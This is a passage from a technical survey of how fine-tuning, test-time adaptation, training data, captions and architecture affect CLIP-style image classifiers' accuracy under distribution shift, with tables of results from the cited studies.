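All these zero-shot scores come from models that never trained on ImageNet's labels. A developer who has labelled images for a task will usually want to train on them, because that raises accuracy on the task. The method that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains only a new last layer. OpenAI's researchers trained a linear probe for CLIP on ImageNet's labels. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, a gain they equate with roughly three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the seven natural shifts fell slightly.

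Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list OpenAI's scores for five of the shifts:

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | CLIP with linear probe (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet (ImageNet's class names) | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
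| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |

On the two sets of video frames, accuracy hardly changed.

Accuracy rises only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, and it rises less than an ordinary model's would have. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted a baseline on the logit scale with slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896. It predicts 64.2 percent on ImageNetV2 for the zero-shot model and 75.8 percent for the probe. Effective robustness, the accuracy above this prediction, therefore falls from 5.9 points to 0.1.

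OpenAI's researchers also trained probes on between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. These few-shot models were still more robust than existing ImageNet models, but their advantage shrank as the number of labels and their ImageNet accuracy grew, and it almost disappeared with the full training set. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the zero-shot model was clearly more robust than a few-shot one.

Learning the prompt instead of the last layer gives a similar result. CoOp replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from 16 labelled images per class and leaves both encoders unchanged. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for CoOp on a CLIP ViT-B/16. ImageNet accuracy rises from 68.3 to 71.5 percent, but average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A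 stays at about 59 percent.

These results fit the idea that training on labelled images teaches models patterns specific to ImageNet, but OpenAI's researchers say they don't know whether that explains the gain.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights as well as the last layer's. Andreassen and colleagues fully fine-tuned BiT networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images, and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 peaked partway through and was gone by the end. Networks trained on ImageNet from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The pretrained networks' effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R also declined from a peak, but some remained at the end.

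In these runs, effective robustness fell while accuracy was still rising on both ImageNet and the shifted images, because shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts. Stopping when effective robustness peaked would have preserved it, but the model would have been less accurate on both kinds of image. The loss is more serious in cases like CLIP's on ImageNet-R, where accuracy on the shifted images drops.

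Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve robustness during fine-tuning. One was a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data so that the network stays accurate on them. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 kept 63 percent accuracy on ImageNet with the buffer and 39 percent without it, but its effective robustness was no better. Keeping the pretraining classes as labels didn't help either. Training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered the network's final accuracy.

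Robust models also classify some images correctly that standard models all get wrong. In one comparison, about 4.8 percent of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model. A BiT network at its peak of effective robustness classified 10 percent of these correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8 percent. A fine-tuned model and its more robust predecessor may therefore be worth combining.

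### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation of how fine-tuning does its damage. They study a two-layer linear model,

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where B turns the input into features and v, the head, turns the features into an answer. A linear probe trains only v. Fine-tuning trains both, usually starting from a random v or from zero. The training data affect B only in directions that the training inputs cover, so features for other directions stay as they were.

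In a simple hypothetical case, inputs have two components, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. Pretraining has already found the right feature, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂, but x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

- A linear probe keeps the feature and raises the head from 0 to 1. It is then correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning raises the head and the weight on x₁ together. With very small steps, they settle at 0.79 and 1.27, whose product is 1, so the training examples are all correct. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, and for the input (0, 1) the model answers 0.79 instead of 1.

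The fine-tuned head fits the part of the features that changed but no longer fits the part that didn't. If the head had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct, and fine-tuning would not have distorted the features.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in linear models, when the pretrained features are good and the shifted data include directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher out-of-distribution error than a linear probe throughout training. They propose training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole network with the probe as its initial head. Their proof that this avoids the error covers only perfect features, for which the probe alone would be enough, so the case for the method is mainly experimental.

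| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy, ten shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, as the theory predicts, because both closely replicate the original data. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3 percent and the probe 67.1 percent.

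The study also measured how far the features moved. On a set of animal images, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small. The two-stage method moved both by only about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that a good starting head protects the features.

However, a good initial classification head isn't enough to preserve accuracy on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP starting with the head made from its class names. This raised their best model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 86.2 percent but lowered its average accuracy over five distribution shifts from 73.4 to 68.6 percent.

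### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). It takes the weights θ₀ of the zero-shot model and the weights θ₁ of the same model after fine-tuning, and averages them one by one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. At 0 the result is the zero-shot model, at 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and at 0.5 every weight is halfway between its zero-shot and fine-tuned values. The next table shows how a CLIP ViT-B/16 performs as α changes. The last column is calculated with the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues.

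| α | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 58.1 | +6.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 62.5 | +4.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 63.5 | +2.7 |
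| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 60.6 | +1.1 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 | +0.5 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test set. The same is true of OpenAI's best CLIP model, the ViT-L/14, which at α = 0.5 reaches 86.8 percent on ImageNet and averages 76.9 percent on the shifted test sets.

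The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is 6.4 points for the zero-shot ViT-B/16, 8.9 for the averaged model (WiSE-FT at α = 0.5) and 10.4 after full fine-tuning. The zero-shot model closes about half of the gap that the baseline predicts for it, while the averaged model closes about 18 percent. WiSE-FT raises accuracy under shift but loses most of the effective robustness, at least on this test set, though for most uses the higher accuracy matters more.

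It is easiest to see why averaging works when fine-tuning has changed only the last layer. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so when the models disagree between two classes, the average follows the model with the larger margin. If the zero-shot model scores "teapot" four units above "bowl" and the fine-tuned model scores "bowl" one unit above "teapot", the average puts "teapot" ahead. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model has the larger margins on ImageNet and the zero-shot model has the larger margins under shift, so the average tends to follow whichever model is better on those images.

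That equivalence no longer holds when every layer has changed. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts typically produces a network that performs no better than chance. WiSE-FT probably avoids this because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one and stayed close to it, but the exact reason is still unknown.

Choosing α is hard because the best value depends on a shift that the developer may not have data for. In the table, ImageNet accuracy is highest at an α of about 0.7, where average accuracy under shift is nearly three points below its peak. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default. Ordinary fine-tuning has a worse version of this problem. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other gave accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

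The method also works beyond ImageNet. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging with α = 0.5 raised performance by 3.5 points on satellite images from new times and places and by 6.2 points on images from new wildlife cameras, although the zero-shot model scored below 30 percent on both. Performance on the original distributions fell by at most 0.3 points. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses the averaged model as a teacher for further fine-tuning, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the averaging to language models.

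### Fine-tuning on captions made from labels

The remedies described so far keep the usual classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with the contrastive loss used to pretrain CLIP. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small teapot", pairs the caption with the image, and continues training both encoders on these pairs. The fine-tuned model then classifies images in the same way as the zero-shot model.

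If a batch contains two teapots, FLYP's loss mistakenly treats the second teapot's caption as a wrong answer for the first. Goyal and colleagues corrected for such repeats, but accuracy went down. They also updated both encoders with the ordinary classification loss, using the same prompts, and that did worse than FLYP too. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter, though nobody has a good explanation of why.

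Averaged over seven shifts, five of them from ImageNet, FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points OOD and 1.8 points ID. It beat the two-stage method of Kumar and colleagues by more than a point on both. With weight averaging, FLYP improved further and beat WiSE-FT by 2 points OOD and 1.6 ID. That comparison sets α by ID accuracy, which isn't the best choice for shifted images. On ImageNet, however, the FLYP curve lies above the others at every level of ID accuracy, so its advantage there doesn't depend on α.

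Fine-tuning with a contrastive loss doesn't preserve robustness by itself. BASIC's developers also fine-tuned their model contrastively on ImageNet, and when Wortsman and colleagues averaged a BASIC model fine-tuned this way with its zero-shot version, accuracy under shift rose by more than 7 points.

### Accuracy and cost compared

Three of the fine-tuning studies used the same CLIP ViT-B/16. The scores below come from two of them and are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

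| Method | Source | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Wortsman and colleagues | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| Linear probe | Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 60.6 |
| Full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head | Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 54.9 |
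| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Wortsman and colleagues | 81.7 | 64.4 |

The 60.6 figure is calculated from the ten-shift average. The studies use different training recipes, so a difference of one or two points between their results means little.

The two-stage method and WiSE-FT both keep the full ImageNet gain and at least match zero-shot accuracy under shift. Neither adds much computation. Kumar and colleagues gave their two stages the same total computation as ordinary fine-tuning. WiSE-FT adds one averaging step and produces a single network of the usual size, and trying another α requires no retraining. However, WiSE-FT needs a model that can already classify the task's images before fine-tuning. FLYP runs and updates the text encoder during training, so each step takes more computation.

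### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation avoids labels altogether and adjusts the classifier to the images it meets in use. One of the best-known methods for CLIP, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), handles each image separately:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it.
2. Classify every copy and keep those with the most confident predictions. The measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p over the classes, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all classes are equally probable.
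3. Average the remaining predictions, and adjust the prompt's vectors so that the entropy of the average falls.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then restore the original prompt.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 test-time adaptation methods in one codebase with a ViT-B/16. The table shows some of the results, using the same four natural shifts as before.

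| Method | What it adjusts | ImageNet (%) | Natural shifts (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 66.7 | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPT | Prompt | 68.9 | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| TPS | Text vector of each class | 70.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| DoTA | Running statistics of each class | 70.7 | 62.5 | 25.8 |
| ZERO | Nothing; copies of the image vote | 68.9 | 60.9 | 23.0 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | – | 57.9 | 35.0 |

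The best methods improve accuracy both under natural shift, by 5 to 6 points, and on ImageNet, by about 4. On ImageNetV2, TPS has an effective robustness of 6.4 points relative to the baseline used above, compared with 7.1 for the zero-shot model. But nearly half of TPS's total gain comes from ImageNet-A. The zero-shot baseline is also about two points lower than in the fine-tuning studies, probably because its prompts are simpler, so better prompts might produce some of the same improvement.

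Most of the benefit comes from using more copies of the image and discarding the uncertain ones. With a single adjustment step, using more copies added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Taking 20 steps instead of one added about 4 points for TPT but took 15 times as long. ZERO makes no adjustment and is still more accurate than TPT on the natural shifts.

These methods shift computation from training to use. TPT takes 0.35 seconds per image, while most methods that don't change the weights take 0.10 to 0.15. DiffTPT, which generates extra views with a diffusion model, takes 21 seconds per image, or nearly 44 hours for ImageNet-A. If the reset in step 4 is skipped, early mistakes lead to later ones. Without any reset, TPT's accuracy fell below 10 percent within about 2,000 images and ended near 3 percent.

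The best method also depends on the type of shift. DeYO recalibrates the network's internal signals, which noise and blur disturb directly. It gains 9.5 points on ImageNet-C but less than one point on the natural shifts.

Seol and colleagues use a whole set of unlabelled target images instead of one image at a time, without changing the model's weights. They group the images' feature vectors into clusters, subtract a weighted average of the cluster centres from each vector, and then correct for classes that the model predicts too often. Average accuracy on the four shifts rises from 59.4 to 60.9 percent. The gain is almost 4 points on sketches, but there is none on ImageNet-A. The method still depends on some labels, because they chose the number of clusters and the strength of the correction using labelled ImageNet validation images.

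## Is it the data, its size, the language or the architecture that makes these models robust?

Zero-shot CLIP differs from an ImageNet model in several ways at once, so comparing the two can't show what made CLIP robust. Finding the cause requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

### More images of the same kind

Results from before CLIP already gave reason to doubt that dataset size explains robustness. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, mainly those trained on extra data had positive effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but the gains were small and didn't grow with the amount of data.

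| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | A larger ImageNet with 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several models) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from JFT | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

The model with the largest gain had far fewer extra images than the others, and the last two models trained on the same collection but had different results. Gains on renditions were sometimes much larger, up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but they were also uneven.

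Taori and colleagues also shrank ImageNet to test the effect of dataset size while keeping the kind of image the same. In one experiment they trained on random subsets ranging from half to 1/32 of the images. In another they trained on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes, and tested the models in this second experiment on the 125 classes they shared. Accuracy changed in both experiments, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They caution that random subsets of ImageNet can only show the effect of adding more images of the same kind, and that size might begin to matter only beyond ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

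### Captions and labels for the same photographs

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, list five possible causes of CLIP's robustness:

- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning which images it contains
- language supervision during training
- text prompts at test time
- the contrastive loss.

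They treat the subsampling results as ruling out size. To isolate language, they needed images with both a class label and the text that someone had originally written about them. No such dataset existed, so they built one, ImageNet-Captions, from ImageNet itself:

1. Take the 14,197,122 image addresses published with an earlier ImageNet release, and keep those that point to Flickr and belong to the 1,000 standard classes. This leaves 642,147 images.
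2. Match these against the standard training set and discard any that aren't in it.
3. Get each photograph's title, description and tags from Flickr.
4. Remove images with profane text. The final set has 463,622 images.

The text includes the name of the right class for 94 percent of the images, though often only in the tags. It isn't always informative. For example, one description of a payphone begins "I might have a thing with telephones".

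Fang and colleagues trained the image encoder of CLIP's ResNet-50 on these photographs, using either the captions and CLIP's contrastive loss or the labels and an ordinary classification layer. Training with labels gave 48.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.5 percent for captions. To compare robustness at similar accuracy, they also trained on smaller subsets of the images.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
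|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of the images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

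Interpolating between the 30 and 40 percent rows gives a label-trained model with the same 31.5 percent ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained one. At that accuracy, the caption-trained model is about 1 point worse on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about 2 points better on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, and that neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. The small lead on ObjectNet is an exception to the trend, but it is much smaller than CLIP's.

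Half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much about language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs, keeping its weights fixed and training only a new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3 percent, but effective robustness didn't improve.

They also replaced the real captions with ones made from the labels, such as "a photo of a payphone". This raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5 percent, slightly above the ordinary classifier's, but again did not improve robustness. The extra words in the real captions had mostly hindered recognition of ImageNet's classes.

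### Web images without a language model

If captions don't cause the robustness, a model that hardly uses them should still get it from the right images. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set are known to have effective robustness. The alternative training had two stages:

1. Train a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that teaches the network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture.
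2. Search the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and their synonyms. If exactly one class appears, use it as the image's label and throw the text away. Then fine-tune the network as an ordinary classifier on these images.

The search found labels for only 1,694,125 images, 11.4 percent of the set. The number of labelled images per class ranged from one to 280,351, and 47 other classes had none.

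| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then text-matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The model trained without a language model is 2.2 points less accurate on ImageNet and 1.1 points less accurate on shifted images, and its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. The images make a larger difference. Interpolating from the earlier table, a label-trained model on ImageNet-Captions with 35.7 percent ImageNet accuracy would average about 14 percent on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. If the YFCC averages cover the same four sets, changing the images makes a difference of 4 to 5 points. This comparison is approximate because the ImageNet-Captions model is a ResNet-50, not a transformer.

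The result depends on the first stage, SimCLR. Without it, the best network trained on the matched labels reached only 5.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. Language still has a role, because the labels come from people's captions. Fang and colleagues describe this role as indirect, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

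### Prompts, losses and the limits of the design

To test the last two candidates, prompts and contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues first ran over a hundred variations of a CLIP model's prompts. They changed the class names, used between 1 and 80 templates, left the templates out, or surrounded the class name with random words. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses has the same effect. They then tested SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing images, after pretraining on ImageNet. All three had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture and use no contrastive loss, did somewhat better for unexplained reasons, but stayed far below CLIP.

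This is good evidence that language and the contrastive loss aren't enough by themselves, but weaker evidence about CLIP's private training data. ImageNet-Captions has less than 1/800 as many images as that data, and the models trained on it are much less accurate than the best CLIP models. Captions might help only at a larger scale or with images more varied than ImageNet's. The test with OpenAI's text encoder addresses part of this objection, but the image encoder in that test was still trained only on ImageNet photographs.

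Fang and colleagues also attribute the robustness to a more diverse distribution without measuring diversity. In their experiments, models trained on YFCC's images are more robust than models trained on ImageNet's, but this could also happen if YFCC contains more pictures that resemble the shifted test sets.

### Different sources, different robustness

Testing one web collection can't show whether web images in general have this effect, so in *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on six sources.

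| Source | Images used | Origin | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15 million | Web pages from Common Crawl | ImageNet-R (joint) |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Web pages | ImageNet-R (joint) |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 selected Reddit forums | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | Stock photograph site | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (joint) |
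| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | – |

On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same trend line. This fits the earlier finding that four web-trained models with different training data each closed about half of the gap there. On the other three test sets, the sources differed widely, and none was best on all three. Wikipedia, the most carefully edited source, wasn't generally better than sources with little filtering.

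Nguyen and colleagues combined two sources with different strengths, mixing 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The trend line for the resulting models lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15 million mixture. On each shift, the mixture therefore had lower effective robustness than its better source, even with twice as many images.

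They found the same pattern when, instead of mixing the data, they averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weight. The results followed the line of a single model trained on the equal mixture. The same held for mixtures and averages of all six sources.

The 30 million result extends the finding about size from ImageNet to web data, though at less than a tenth of CLIP's scale. Robustness on a particular test set seems to depend on what share of the training data comes from the source that suits it. The interpolation is hard to explain by diversity alone, because two sources together should then do better than either one.

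### Labels on a smaller budget

Surveys of published models had pointed to language and size. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, looked for models with at least 75 percent ImageNet accuracy that kept at least 90 percent of it under natural shift. Of more than 200 models, only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC qualified. All three combined a large image encoder with contrastive training on captions and at least 400 million examples. But no published model had been trained on the same web images with labels instead of captions, so the survey couldn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

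The same group ran that comparison a year later and reached a different conclusion. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes so that small training sets could still produce accurate models. They built a dataset called JANuS from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, in which every image has both a label and a caption. The ImageNet part includes over 50,000 new photographs they checked by hand. They selected the LAION and YFCC images by searching the captions for the 100 class names.

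The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Accuracy under shift is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

| Training images | Approximate number | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, with OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, with LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
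| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

The largest JANuS model is comparable in accuracy and robustness to OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In the last row, training on twelve million ImageNet pictures gave lower accuracy under shift than training on 480,000 pictures from ImageNet and LAION, but higher accuracy on ImageNet itself. When Feuer and colleagues trained models on JANuS captions instead of labels, the models were never more robust, and with about 480,000 images or more they were less robust.

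This doesn't mean that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general, because every JANuS image was chosen for one of the 100 classes in the test, while CLIP's data wasn't limited to those classes. The models also trained with stronger augmentation than CLIP, including colour changes and blur, which probably helps on renditions. A CLIP model had filtered the LAION images, so CLIP's own training contributed to the data selection. Feuer and colleagues report raw accuracy under shift, using the best of several checkpoints, and only 35 of the 100 classes appear in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

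Their larger survey of over 650 published models does not rule out that language helps. Below 400 million training images, they found no reliable advantage for caption-trained models on the full ImageNet task. Above that number, such models may have an advantage, but there are too few comparable label-trained models to tell.

More recently, *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same images. DINO learns from images alone, without captions. The paper reports comparable robustness for the two, with CLIP ahead on fine-grained recognition, by 9.3 points in one case. DINO can't classify from class names, so the comparison is probably between their image features, not between zero-shot classifiers.

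### How captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute the claim that only the images matter for robustness. They prove, for linear encoders, that contrastive training with detailed captions can avoid misleading features that models learn when trained on labels.

Their first mechanism concerns variation within a class, again with cows on grass as the example. Cows vary a lot in shape and colour, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so a classifier trained on labels finds grass the more reliable clue. In the mathematical version, each image has a class y, which is +1 or −1, and two features:

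core feature = y + noise with variance σ²

misleading feature = a + very little noise

In training, a equals y with probability p. In the shifted test, a is random. Xue and colleagues show that contrastive training gives an image and a text the similarity

similarity ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · (feature i of the image) · (feature j of the text),

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between feature i in the training images and feature j in their captions. If the captions describe both features, the core feature has a weight of 1 + σ². A feature that varies more gets *more* weight, because its variations appear in both the image and the caption and help to match them. The misleading feature enters only through its covariance with the core feature, 2p − 1, since the test prompt describes a cow without any particular background.

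Taking σ² = 1 and p = 0.95, and ignoring the noise in the misleading feature, gives the following accuracies.

| Classifier | Weight of core feature | Weight of misleading feature | Accuracy in training conditions (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for the training labels | 2 | 2.94 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| Contrastive, with detailed captions | 2 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 81.8 |

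The contrastive classifier is slightly less accurate in training conditions but far more accurate under shift, much like zero-shot CLIP compared with an ImageNet model.

The second mechanism passes information between classes. If every tree in the "tree" class has green leaves, a model trained on labels may treat green leaves as part of what makes a tree. A caption can correct this by mentioning a bare tree behind a wolf, a detail that the label "wolf" omits. Both mechanisms need captions that describe such details, and Xue and colleagues find that the advantage disappears when the captions are only labels. They support the theory with a synthetic experiment and with CLIP models trained on two captioned datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions.

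This proof and the experiments of Fang and colleagues are compatible. The proof shows that captions can help when they describe the relevant features, but the titles and tags that Flickr users write often leave out the background, pose or colour. Ordinary web captions may therefore contribute little even if better ones would help. Under the theory, captions should also help most where backgrounds are misleading. The 2-point lead on ObjectNet in the ImageNet-Captions experiment is consistent with this, but one small result is weak evidence.

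Some objects appear in web data thousands of times as often as others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that a class's frequency in the training data affects accuracy on that class less in CLIP than in models trained on labels. They use "robustness" to mean this tolerance of uneven training data, not a smaller loss of accuracy on shifted images.

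CLIP is less biased towards common classes partly because it compares each image only with the captions in its batch. In ImageNet-Captions, a batch of 1,024 contains only about 600 distinct classes. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, so common classes always compete with rare ones. When Wen and colleagues gave a label-trained model a random selection of classes at each step, it became much less biased towards common classes, reaching about the same level as a CLIP model trained on label-based captions. About 100 classes at a time worked best. This part of CLIP's advantage therefore comes from the form of the training task and doesn't require language. More descriptive captions reduced the bias further and also raised accuracy, which agrees with the theory of Xue and colleagues that detail matters.

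### Can architecture outweigh data?

Feuer and colleagues argue that architecture can strongly affect robustness when the data stay the same. Their main example compares VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with VOLO-D5, an attention-based network from 2021, both trained on ImageNet alone. ImageNet accuracy rises from 71.6 to 85.7 percent, and average accuracy on the four shifted sets rises from 26.6 to 59.4 percent.

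The gain of 33 points is less impressive when broken down by test set. Averaged over three lists of classes, it is 15 points on ImageNetV2, about what the rise in ImageNet accuracy would predict. It is 29 to 30 points on sketches and renditions, and 51 on ImageNet-A, whose construction puts any network weaker than a ResNet-50 near chance. In controlled tests, the newer architecture did worse under shift. A small vision transformer trained on the 2.4 million JANuS images averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the ResNet-50.

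*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for architecture. It replaces both of CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary instead of comparing every part with every other. On ImageNet-O, its two models score 49.8 and 48.1 percent after training on 12 million image-text pairs. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times as large, scores 42.3 percent. The paper presents this as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh data scale.

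The comparison with LAION-2B covers only ImageNet-O, which is an odd basis for the claim. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to test whether a model can detect that something is unfamiliar. It doesn't measure the accuracy gap, because that requires both test sets to have the same classes. The next table compares the CLIMP model that uses Mamba-2 as its text encoder with the best transformer that Shabtay and colleagues trained on the same 12 million pairs.

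| Test set | CLIMP (%) | Transformer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5 | 40.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0 | 34.4 | +2.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6 | 16.3 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 40.1 | +9.7 |

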